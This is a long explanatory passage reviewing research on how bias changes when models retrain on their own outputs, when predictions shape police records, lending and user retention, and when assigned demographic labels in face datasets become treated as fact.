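Two further tests gave conflicting results. CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of nearly identical sentences and counts how often the model gives the stereotyped one a higher probability, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. In the seeded, continued run, the share rose from 57.8 per cent to 61.3 in the first round but ended below its starting point, at 55.6. The SoFA score, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the same stereotype for different identities, rose in every round, doubling from 0.51 to 1.02. The human-only comparison covers neither test.

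### A level the model drifts towards

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) found in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* that bias could rise or fall depending on where it started. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse". The model wrote five new instructions from each one, then five from each of those, reaching 6,250 in the third generation. The researchers began with three sets of instructions, with the bias set low, medium or high.

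They measured bias in two main ways. The first used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. An instruction counted as biased if its embedding was much closer to the typical male-associated instruction than to the typical female-associated one, or the reverse. For the second, they calculated what share of the instructions that mentioned gender paired a pronoun with a stereotypical job.

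| Starting set | Embedding measure, start to third generation | Pronoun measure, start to third generation |
|---|---|---|
| Low bias | 0.080 to 0.109 (+36%) | 0.200 to 0.342 (+71%) |
| Medium bias | 0.180 to 0.134 (−26%) | 0.467 to 0.579 (+24%) |
| High bias | 0.273 to 0.203 (−26%) | 0.542 to 0.535 (−1%) |

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude from the embedding measure that the model has its own bias level, somewhere between 0.11 and 0.13, and that the instructions drift towards it whether they start above or below it. The pronoun results seem to contradict this, but they would also fit if the level were higher, perhaps around 0.55. Bias in the low-bias set would then still have been rising when the experiment stopped.

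The evidence that bias settles at an exact level is thin. The high-bias set was still at 0.203 after three generations, well above that supposed level. In the low-bias set, the starting rate of 0.080 represents only four instructions out of 50, and one more would have made it 0.100. The embedding measure can also count an instruction about nursing as biased even if it doesn't mention women, so some of the decline could have come from instructions moving away from the topic of jobs.

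Kattamuri and colleagues fed the model's outputs back to it as prompts and never retrained it, so its parameters, and any tendencies they contain, stayed the same. In a loop with retraining, those tendencies can change too.

Theory gives a reason to expect stereotypes to settle at a stable level. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes iterated learning, which began as a model of how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. If every learner has the same prior, meaning its expectations before it sees any examples, and uses the rules of probability to combine that prior with the examples it receives, the chain of learners ends up reflecting the prior, whatever the first examples were. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this to language models that train on their own output, with the model's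 built-in tendencies as the prior.

A simple version of the mathematics shows why bias can move in either direction. Let x be the share of stereotyped descriptions in one model's output, and p the share that the model would produce from its own tendencies alone. If the next model gives weight w to its training data, its share is

x′ = w·x + (1 − w)·p, so x′ − p = w·(x − p).

Each round multiplies the distance between the dataset's share of stereotyped descriptions and p by w. With w = 0.8 and p = 60 per cent, a share that starts at 30 per cent rises to about 50 per cent after five rounds, and one that starts at 90 per cent falls to about 70 per cent. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would report that the loop amplifies bias or reduces it, depending on the starting share.

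More data per round brings w closer to 1 and slows the movement. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* passed on 50,000 passages each round, far more than is usual in experiments with human learners, and describes the effect as slower but still present. But real models aren't ideal reasoners, and the formula assumes that p stays fixed.

### Political slant in news articles

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) retrained GPT-2 over ten generations of synthetic news. They started with 1,518 real articles about US politics, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. In each generation, the model received the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and continued each block. The next model trained on those continuations. A classifier then labelled the results left, centre or right.

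Before any of this training, 46.8 per cent of GPT-2's articles leaned right and 47.9 per cent were centrist. The right-leaning share rose to 53.7 per cent after training on the balanced human articles, which should have evened out the imbalance. It kept rising as the model trained on synthetic text, peaked at 67.6 per cent in the sixth generation and then stabilised. The centrist share stayed at about 35 per cent, leaving almost no left-leaning articles. A rise followed by a plateau would be expected if the model were drifting towards a level of its own.

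One NBC News article, about Donald Trump's difficulty in softening a position on immigration, originally referred to "undocumented immigrants". Every synthetic generation used "illegal immigrants" instead. By the fourth generation, the text had dropped the electoral dilemma and mostly praised Trump's character.

The text also deteriorated, with repeated sentences in the first synthetic version and mostly incoherent articles by the tenth generation. The classifier had performed well on human articles, with an F1 score of 0.92, but it had to give every article a political label, even those that barely made sense. Always choosing the most probable next word probably made the repetition worse, as beam search did in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. Perplexity fell here too, even as the writing got worse.

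Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that bias amplification and model collapse have different causes inside the model. Of 9,216 neurons, they found 3,243 whose changes correlated with changes in slant and 1,033 whose changes correlated with changes in text quality. The groups shared 389 neurons, and two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 by chance. The overlap is compatible with separate processes, but these correlations can't show that any of the neurons caused the slant.

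### Larger models

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, using the same collection of news articles and a similar classifier. They also simulated users who leave when a model serves them badly, by reducing the share of left-leaning articles in every round. To separate the effect of these reductions from that of synthetic text, they ran the same reductions with real articles.

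| Llama 3.1 8B, training text and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, continued | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Model-written, continued | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Real, restarted | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 60.9 |
| Model-written, restarted | 55.9 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

(Percentage of continuations classified as right-leaning, on a balanced test set.)

The first model already leaned away from its data, because 60 per cent of its training articles were left-leaning. After three rounds, synthetic text had added 11.6 points of slant beyond the real articles when training continued from the previous model, but only 4.0 points when training restarted.

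This is better evidence than the biographies that bias can grow while general ability declines little. In the continued run, the MMLU score fell only from 58.2 to 56.5 per cent while the slant rose by more than 15 points. Text quality, however, dropped in the first round from 2.54 to 2.28 out of a maximum of 3, so someone who checked the writing then would have had a warning.

Both studies found a shift to the right, but they aren't independent, since they use the same articles and classification method. Wang, Wu and colleagues also mention earlier research that used political questionnaires and ratings of news and found a left-leaning bias in ChatGPT and Gemini. Which way a model leans can depend on whether it is answering a questionnaire or continuing an article.

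In the 2026 study's mathematics task, by contrast, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard questions tended to shrink over the rounds. Keeping the old data preserved more of both the gap and the models' mathematical ability, which suggests that the gap shrank because the models were getting worse at the problems. The same may have happened with the few-shot biographies.

### Pay recommendations

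*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* used Llama 3.1 8B in the loop that widened the gap in recommended pay in men's favour. The prompts for the synthetic biographies didn't mention gender, and Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for five of the six professions in the study, including professor and software engineer. Balancing the number of men and women in a dataset therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent this kind of bias.

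The researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, on a larger set of 89,600 biographies, half of which they replaced with synthetic ones. The effect reversed. Recommended pay fell for men and rose for women, and the model recommended more women for jobs. They suggest that alignment tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to reflect values such as fairness, had made GPT-4o-mini favour historically under-represented groups, and that its synthetic text strengthened this preference. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the idea that each model shifts the data towards its own tendencies.

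### Generated pictures

*Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, the earliest large test with pictures, covered one round of generation and training rather than a full loop. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from the captions of two datasets, one of which had almost 2.8 million images. They replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the original images with generated ones and trained other models on each version.

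In image search, as generated pictures replaced real ones, the gap between age groups widened, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin tones didn't change on one dataset. About half of the comparisons for the image-search model showed no clear trend. A measure of skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in one captioning model, and started and ended at 2.2 in another.

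The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the original data were already very unbalanced, with 3,166 lighter-skinned and 318 darker-skinned people in one labelled sample, so biased replacements may not have made them much worse. The second is that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, which would make it harder for the next model to learn anything about gender or age. This second explanation is not very reassuring now, because image generators have become much better at faces.

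*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a separate study of Stable Diffusion, shows that the choice of comparison can make bias appear to grow. It found that women made up 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10 per cent of those in generated ones. However, many training captions mentioned gender, while the prompts didn't. When the researchers compared the generated pictures only with training pictures whose captions also left gender out, the amplification for engineers disappeared.

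### What decides the direction

The model's own tendency matters most when little else constrains the data. GPT-2 shifted politically to the right after training on a balanced set of articles, and Llama and GPT-4o-mini moved pay recommendations in opposite directions. Whether a loop strengthens a stereotype therefore depends partly on whether the data start above or below the level the model would reach by itself.

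That level is more stable when developers restart from the same model every round. Llama's slant almost stopped rising between the second and third rounds when training restarted, but kept rising when training continued from the previous model. In the seeded biographies, too, most of the restarted run's rise came in the first round, while the continued run jumped later. The few-shot biographies don't fit this pattern, probably because the continued model broke down. The difference between restarting and continuing may explain why Kattamuri and colleagues saw an equilibrium while others saw growth, since a model's tendencies stay the same if it isn't retrained.

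Decoding, the rule for choosing each next word, probably matters too, but these experiments don't isolate its effect. GPT-2's articles came from a deterministic rule, and the biographies used for retraining came from random sampling at a single setting. The clearest comparison of decoding rules is Taori and Hashimoto's, but it concerned toxicity and repetition rather than stereotypes about groups.

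Human text pulls the output towards whatever the human text contains. If a fraction h of each round's data is human, with a share H of stereotyped descriptions, the simple formula settles at

x* = [w·h·H + (1 − w)·p] / [1 − w·(1 − h)].

With w = 0.8, p = 60 per cent and H = 30 per cent, the output settles at 51 per cent if a tenth of the data is human and at 40 per cent if half is. Even with only human data, it would settle at 36 per cent, because the model adds some of its own tendency in each generation.

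GPT-2 gave a similar result. When Wang, Wu and colleagues included 10 per cent real articles in every round, 41.9 per cent of the tenth generation's articles leaned right. That was below the peak of 67.6 per cent without real articles, but still above the one third expected of balanced output. When they kept all earlier data, the right-leaning share was 42.7 per cent. In another run, they began with only centrist articles, and the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent even with real articles included. The human data were all centrist, so the model was moving closer to them, although Wang, Wu and colleagues count the rise as a failure to prevent amplification.

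The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion even within one experiment. In the seeded, continued run of biographies, the gap between male and female physicians was 14.8 points at the start, 43.7 in round four and 11.8 in round five. Someone who stopped after round four would have reported that the model was getting much worse at recognising women as doctors compared with men. Someone who stopped after round five would have reported a slight improvement, although the gap for nurses was then at its largest.

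## How outputs change people and records that later become data

In most of the experiments so far, a model's output went straight into the next training set. Output can also reach the data through people, who act on a prediction or come to believe what a picture suggests.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Researchers have studied this route most closely in predictive policing, where a police force uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen and sends patrols there. PredPol, one of the largest US vendors, adapted its method from models of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its predicted crime rate for an area at time t as

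λ(t) = μ + Σ a·ω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the area's background rate and the sum runs over past incidents there, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the prediction by an amount that depends on a, and the effect fades at rate ω. Only recorded incidents count, so the program really forecasts where the police will record crime.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that didn't depend on police data. They made the estimate by combining a national health survey on drug use with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

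Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. They assumed here that extra patrols find no extra crime, so this result involves no feedback. In a second simulation, they added 20 per cent to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the additions back in. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted areas and the rest then kept widening.

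The 20 per cent is an assumption, and a national survey may not describe Oakland well. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group answers in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because even representative records would become unrepresentative once patrols found additional crime in the places they targeted. The premise that patrols find additional crime is plausible for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, but less so for burglary, which victims usually report.

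### An urn with two colours

Ensign and colleagues explain the runaway effect with an urn. One officer patrols two districts, and the urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. They add no ball for the district they didn't visit.

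Suppose a visit uncovers a crime with probability 0.2 in the first district and 0.1 in the second, and the urn starts with ten balls for each. The first district has two thirds of the crime, so it should get 67 per cent of the patrols. If the counts are A and B, the expected number of new balls per day is

0.2 · A/(A + B) for the first district and 0.1 · B/(A + B) for the second.

The first count, A, grows twice as fast relative to its size as the second count, B. Whenever B doubles, A quadruples, so A = B²/10 if we ignore chance.

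| Balls for second district | Balls for first district | First district's share | Days of patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 67% | 250 |
| 50 | 250 | 83% | 1,600 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 91% | 5,850 |

After 250 days the share is exactly right, but nothing keeps it at that value. One officer would take 16 years to reach the last row, while a force with 16 patrols a day would take about one year.

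Ensign and colleagues show that the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference, but this can take a very long time. In their example, two districts have crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent. If each started with ten records, the busier district wouldn't get 91 per cent of the patrols until the other had 100 billion records. A program that discards old records, as PredPol does, can drift much faster, because the total stops growing and new records keep their influence.

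If the two rates were identical, the share would settle at a random level. If each side started with ten balls, the share would typically end up about 11 percentage points above or below half, and further patrols would never correct the imbalance.

Residents also report crimes, wherever officers are patrolling. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both follow the true rates, the first district's share in the worked example settles at about 73 per cent instead of rising towards 100. Ensign and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. The busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. With discovered crimes alone, the urn model sent every patrol there. Adding reported crimes brought the district's share closer to the correct figure but did not fully remove the error.

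Their correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes. After each discovery, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball has the other district's colour. A district that gets 90 per cent of the patrols therefore loses 90 per cent of its discovered records, and one that gets 10 per cent loses 10. The chance of adding a ball on a given day becomes

0.2 · AB/(A + B)² for the first district and 0.1 · AB/(A + B)² for the second.

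The counts now affect both districts equally, so new records arrive in a ratio of two to one and the share settles at 67 per cent. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people the survey was more likely to reach. Ensign and colleagues also filtered PredPol's input this way in 300 simulated one-year runs. Its predictions were still noisy, but they then fluctuated around the right share.

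The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop and search more people in one district, the filter will preserve that difference, because it adjusts only for the number of visits. The model also leaves out deterrence and assumes that patrols should be proportional to crime, which a district's residents might dispute.

There is much less evidence from real police forces. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, reported that few independent reviews existed because vendors hadn't released their raw data, and that Lum and Isaac had used no actual PredPol predictions. According to Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), an investigation published in 2021 found that the software disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. PredPol responded to such criticism by saying that its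 algorithm uses no data on race. A feedback loop would produce predictions like these, but so would biased records alone. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. As of 2026, the case for a runaway loop still rests mainly on mathematics and simulation.

### When retraining settles down

Performative prediction describes such loops more generally, with a data distribution D(θ) that depends on the deployed model's parameters θ. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a penalty for the model's error on an example z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

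PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model θₛ meets a different condition:

θₛ minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θₛ).

The second definition keeps the data fixed while comparing models, which is why a stable model need not be an optimal one.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, working with Perdomo and Zrnic in 2020, proved exactly how weakly the data must respond to the model for repeated retraining to reach a stable point. If the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution may move by at most ε times that distance. (They measure the movement of the data by the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other, as if moving earth.) The loss must curve upwards at least as sharply as a constant γ, and its slope must not change faster than a constant β. Retraining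 then converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

Without these conditions, retraining may never reach a stable model. In one example, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so each new model predicts the opposite of the last.

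A stable point need not be fair, as the example of the lender whose higher interest rates cause defaults shows. The mathematics here comes from the same paper's example of a biased coin. Suppose two groups of borrowers would default 40 and 60 per cent of the time if the lender treated them alike, and each 10 points of difference in their predicted risk adds 2 points to the difference in their actual default rates.

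The first model learns the original gap of 20 points. Once the lender acts on its predictions, the real gap grows to 24 points. The next model learns the 24-point gap, which then grows to 24.8, and with further rounds it settles at 25. The predictions now match the outcomes exactly, at 37.5 and 62.5 per cent. But a fifth of the gap exists only because of the model, and nothing in the lender's records shows this.

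The performatively optimal model would be worse for the second group. It would predict a gap of 33 points and produce an actual gap of about 27, because extreme outcomes are easier to predict, so pushing the groups apart lowers the average loss. Neither definition refers to groups. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the stable point as an equilibrium where the decision-maker has no incentive to choose another model, though the borrowers may have good reason to want one.

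Newer theoretical work shows stability under weaker conditions. For example, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a result that holds for any distribution map, that is, no matter how the data respond to the model. Such results give more reason to expect that a loop will settle, but not that the outcome will be fair.

### Users who leave

People can also respond to a model by giving up on it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analyse a service that makes more errors for some groups than for others. If λₖ is the expected number of users from group k, then in the next round it is

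λₖ · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ,

where Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the share of users who stay, and bₖ is the number of new arrivals. The share who stay falls as the loss rises. A group that leaves also takes its data with it, so the next model serves its remaining members worse.

A system that starts out fair may not stay fair. Suppose half of an app's users want its only setting at −1 and half want it at +1. The developers choose the average of what current users want, which is 0, so both groups are equally dissatisfied. If slightly more users then happen to leave the first group than the second, the average moves towards what the second group wants, and more of the first group leave. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the imbalance grows if users are sensitive enough to errors and if a gain for one group harms the other enough. The setting then drifts to what one group wants.

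In a simulation, two groups started with equal size and similar accuracy, but one group's accuracy usually began to drop rapidly after about 300 rounds. By round 500 of one run, the service had almost no data from that group.

The researchers also collected answers from 1,000 crowdworker assignments. They trained simple autocomplete systems on tweets with different proportions of African-American English and standard American English. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system, then said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate user retention over time. For African-American English, simulated retention was about 70 per cent with ordinary training and 85 per cent with a method that gives extra weight to the worst-served examples.

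The workers weren't necessarily speakers of the dialect they typed, and people who say they would leave may not do so. A company could also easily miss real departures. Its average satisfaction score could even rise, because the least satisfied users would no longer be answering the survey.

### Image search and hiring choices

A model's output can also change people's beliefs about who does what. (People may come to see themselves differently too, which Ian Hacking called a looping effect, but the experiments here concern how people see others.)

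Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries and compared the numbers of men and women in the first 100 results. Countries with more gender inequality had a higher proportion of men in their results, with a standardised coefficient of 0.47. A repeat with 52 countries gave 0.50. These correlations between countries don't establish how inequality gets into the results.

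They then showed 130 people in the United States image results for four jobs that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wigmaker). The people pictured for each job were either 90 per cent men or half men and half women. Asked who was more likely to do the job, participants chose a woman 31 per cent of the time after the mostly male pictures and 58 per cent after the balanced ones. When choosing between a man and a woman to hire, they were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after the balanced pictures. In a statistical analysis, participants' changed idea of who does the job accounted for about two thirds of this difference.

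The balanced pictures caused most of the change. Participants had already assumed that men did these jobs, and the mostly male pictures didn't significantly strengthen that assumption. In a follow-up with 137 people, mostly male pictures did strengthen it, with a coefficient of 0.11, but pictures in which 70 per cent of the people were women weakened it about three times as much.

Beliefs about unfamiliar jobs are probably unusually easy to change. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 experiment in which image search shifted people's estimates of the gender balance in occupations by about 7 per cent. Vlasceanu and Amodio also measured the effect immediately after a single viewing, and their participants made no real hiring decisions.

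### People who learn a network's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a bias from people to a model and back to other people. Fifty participants looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65 per cent of new sets as "more sad".

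The network amplified the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it answered "more sad" every time, just as a tagger would if it always picked the more likely label.

Another 50 people then did the task alongside the biased network. On each trial, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answers became more biased over the course of the task. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9 per cent beforehand to an average of 56.3 per cent (a shift of 0.84 standard deviations) and reached 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks.

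The bias therefore grew from 3 points in the first group's answers to about 6 points in the later group's. If every round had the same effect, the bias would double each time, at least at first. But Glickman and Sharot didn't complete the loop by training a second network on the later group's answers, so the experiment covers only one pass from people to a model and back.

When participants saw other people's answers instead of the network's, they didn't become more biased. Who they thought gave the answers also mattered. Participants who thought the network was a person learned less of its bias, reaching 55.3 per cent in the last block. Those who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI reached 54.6 per cent.

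In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right. After 30 trials with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their own average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both influenced them about equally.

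The third experiment, with 100 participants, used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced white men in 85 per cent of its pictures when asked for a financial manager. Participants chose which of six people, of different races and genders, was most likely to be a financial manager. Those shown the generated pictures picked the white man 32.4 per cent of the time beforehand and 38.2 per cent afterwards. Among those shown abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The difference between the groups was moderate, at 0.46 standard deviations, and the study didn't test how long the effect lasted.

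### Generated faces

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, examined a later version of the same generator, Stable Diffusion XL. In 10,000 pictures of "a person", 65 per cent of the people were men, compared with half in a sample of the generator's training images. White people made up 47 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in the sample. For 16 professions, including doctor and professor, at least 90 per cent of the pictures showed men. The generator also made people of the same race look alike. Nearly all the Middle Eastern men it depicted had beards, brown skin and traditional clothes.

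In a preregistered experiment, people became less biased about race and gender after seeing a diverse range of generated faces, and more biased after seeing a less diverse range. Labelling the faces as AI-generated had no detectable effect, although the label did have an effect in Glickman and Sharot's face-judging task. One possible reason is that viewers take a picture as an example of what, say, doctors look like, whoever made it, but give an answer more weight if they trust its source. If so, labelling generated pictures may do little to stop them from changing people's beliefs.

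### From a changed mind to a new dataset

| Study | What it tests | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | Whether biased police records lead to biased predictions | That patrols find 20 per cent more crime where the algorithm sends them |
| Ensign and colleagues | What follows mathematically when patrols depend on records and records on patrols | How police really patrol and record crime |
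| Hashimoto and colleagues | Whether the mix of training data affects users' stated willingness to stay | That users act on what they say and developers retrain on those who remain |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio | Whether search results affect beliefs and imagined hiring choices | That such choices change later search results |
| Glickman and Sharot | Whether a network amplifies human bias and people then learn it | That a later model trains on those people's judgements |
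| AlDahoul and colleagues | Whether generated faces affect people's biases | Any effect of those biases on later data |

The experiments on beliefs all stop before a changed judgement enters a dataset. In hiring, that could happen when an employer's record of whom it chose becomes training data for the next screening system. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes experiments in which people worked with a moderately biased hiring system and matched its racial preferences almost exactly. They resisted only when the bias was extreme. Those experiments also end with the decision. A real employer's later records would cover only the people it hired, so the employer couldn't learn from them that the system had been wrong about rejected candidates.

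## How an assigned label comes to be treated as fact

Many datasets of faces record only what a person or program thought someone looked like, whereas an employer's records describe hiring decisions the employer made. After a few rounds of reuse, it can be hard to tell that a label such as "female" or "Asian" began as a guess from a photograph.

UTKFace is a collection of more than 20,000 face photographs from the internet. Each file name labels the person with an age, a 0 for male or a 1 for female, and a digit from 0 to 4 for race. It also includes the date and time of collection, but not who or what judged the face. On the dataset's web page, the research group AICIP explains that an algorithm called DEX estimated the "ground truth" for all three attributes, and a human annotator then checked the estimates. According to ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI* page, the developers of DEX trained it on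 celebrity photographs from IMDb and Wikipedia, with labels for age and gender. They don't mention race, so it is unclear how DEX could have estimated it.

AICIP explains all this on the web page and invites corrections. But someone who copies only the files gets a 2 for "Asian" with no sign that an algorithm proposed it.

### Judging a face

Most face datasets come with less explanation than UTKFace. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined 92 image databases that researchers used for facial analysis. In 33 of them every image had a gender label, and 15 of those also had race labels. Only 4 of the 33 had documentation describing how annotators assigned gender, and only 6 of the 15 had documentation describing how they assigned race.

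The few descriptions of how labels were assigned show how much judgement this can involve. MORPH, a database built from public records, included 33 people whose recorded race was inconsistent. Its creators settled some cases by choosing the label that appeared on at least half of the person's photographs, and others by inspecting the pictures until most of the team agreed. They labelled the rest "Other". Someone who sees only the finished labels can't tell which ones were settled this way.

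Three online workers judged each face in PubFig, and the dataset includes only the labels on which all three agreed. Requiring agreement removes careless mistakes, but also the evidence that people disagree about some faces. IBM's Diversity in Faces kept more information. It included both gender labels from human workers and automated estimates, made with a method from DEX's developers, so users could compare the two.

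Annotators usually choose from a list that someone else wrote, possibly for another purpose. For example, the categories in ImageNet, the image collection behind much of modern computer vision, came from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, call this the "WordNet effect". When ImageNet's creators reviewed its 2,832 categories of people, they concluded that only 158 should stay. They judged up to 1,593 "non-imageable", meaning roughly that a picture can't show who belongs in them.

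Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of those categories in Tencent ML-Images, another dataset built on WordNet, including "orphan" and "bad person". A dictionary needs an entry for "orphan", but using the word as an image category requires someone to guess from a picture whether a person is an orphan. Tiny Images, an older collection of about 80 million pictures, had inherited racial slurs as categories. Its creators withdrew it after the press covered Prabhu and Birhane's findings.

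Specialists in algorithmic fairness don't agree on a list of racial categories either. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) reviewed 60 papers from the early years of a leading fairness conference. Of these, 24 used specific racial categories, in 14 different schemes, and only 9 of the 24 gave a reason for their choice. Sometimes the reason was that the data already used those categories. In another case, a 2018 paper had argued for classifying faces by skin type, using a scale from dermatology, and a 2020 paper cited it as precedent for using skin colour in place of race.

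### What a model learns from the label

A model trained on assigned labels learns the annotators' habits. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, used this to test whether racial categories mean the same thing in different datasets. They trained a separate classifier on each of four face datasets that used the same categories: Black, White, Asian and South Asian. Two of the datasets were BFW and FairFace. The classifier trained on BFW matched 90.3 per cent of the labels in BFW but only 64.1 per cent of those in FairFace.

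BFW shows only 800 people, so part of that drop could come from a lack of variety. To check, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on the four full datasets did. Each dataset's annotators therefore probably followed different rules, as well as looking at different faces.

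The four classifiers then judged photographs of people from eight ethnic groups. Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.96 for Korean faces and 0.94 for Icelandic ones, but 0.49 for Sardinian, 0.47 for Filipino and 0.35 for Balochi faces. Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, but the differences in agreement are large. High agreement probably means that a face fits a type that all four datasets share, which does not prove that the label is correct.

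Given a photo of a face, a classifier typically returns a label with a confidence score, such as "Asian, 0.97". At best, the score estimates how often similar faces have the label "Asian" in the training data. It doesn't measure how the person would describe themselves, or whether another dataset's annotators would agree with the label. Two classifiers trained on different datasets can give the same face different labels, each with a score of 0.97.

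A label's confidence score often disappears at the next step. To make the *15M Multimodal Facial Image-Text Dataset* (2024), researchers had a model predict attributes of faces and kept predictions with a probability above 0.85. They put these into sentence templates, and a language model rewrote the sentences as natural descriptions. Even if the probabilities were accurate, about one in seven of the labels just above the threshold would be wrong. But captions based on those labels can sound as definite as the rest, and without the scores, a developer training on the captions can't give the doubtful ones less weight.

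### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text, now supply many such labels. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used them to label the people in a huge collection of web pictures in order to audit it. They had three models label gender in 3 million image regions and selected 100,000; all three agreed on nearly all of these. They trained a classifier on this selection and used it to label almost 200 million detected people. They labeled race in a similar way, using seven categories from earlier datasets. They acknowledge that these categories mix race and ethnicity inconsistently, and say they kept them to match earlier work.

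The gender classifier matched 97.2 per cent of the labels in its test set, but those labels came from the same three models. On FACET, an existing dataset with human labels, it scored 90 per cent. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that errors in FACET's labels may explain the lower figure. They may be right, but someone who trusted FACET would count the same disagreements as the classifier's mistakes.

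Their comparison with human judges is more informative. Two people labelled 648 of the images by race, and the researchers computed Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two labellers agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.654 between the two people and 0.638, on average, between a person and the classifier. That supports using the classifier as a stand-in for a human observer of these pictures. It also means that the human observers often disagreed, so for many faces the picture alone doesn't settle which label is right.

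Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *FaceLLM*, turned stored labels into training text more directly. They took 10,954 faces from FairFace and had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe each one in eight ways. The prompts included the face's stored gender, ethnicity and age range, sometimes introduced by "We know that". The researchers asked GPT-4o to base its description on what was visible and not to mention that the prompt had supplied these labels. They then deleted the labels from the questions.

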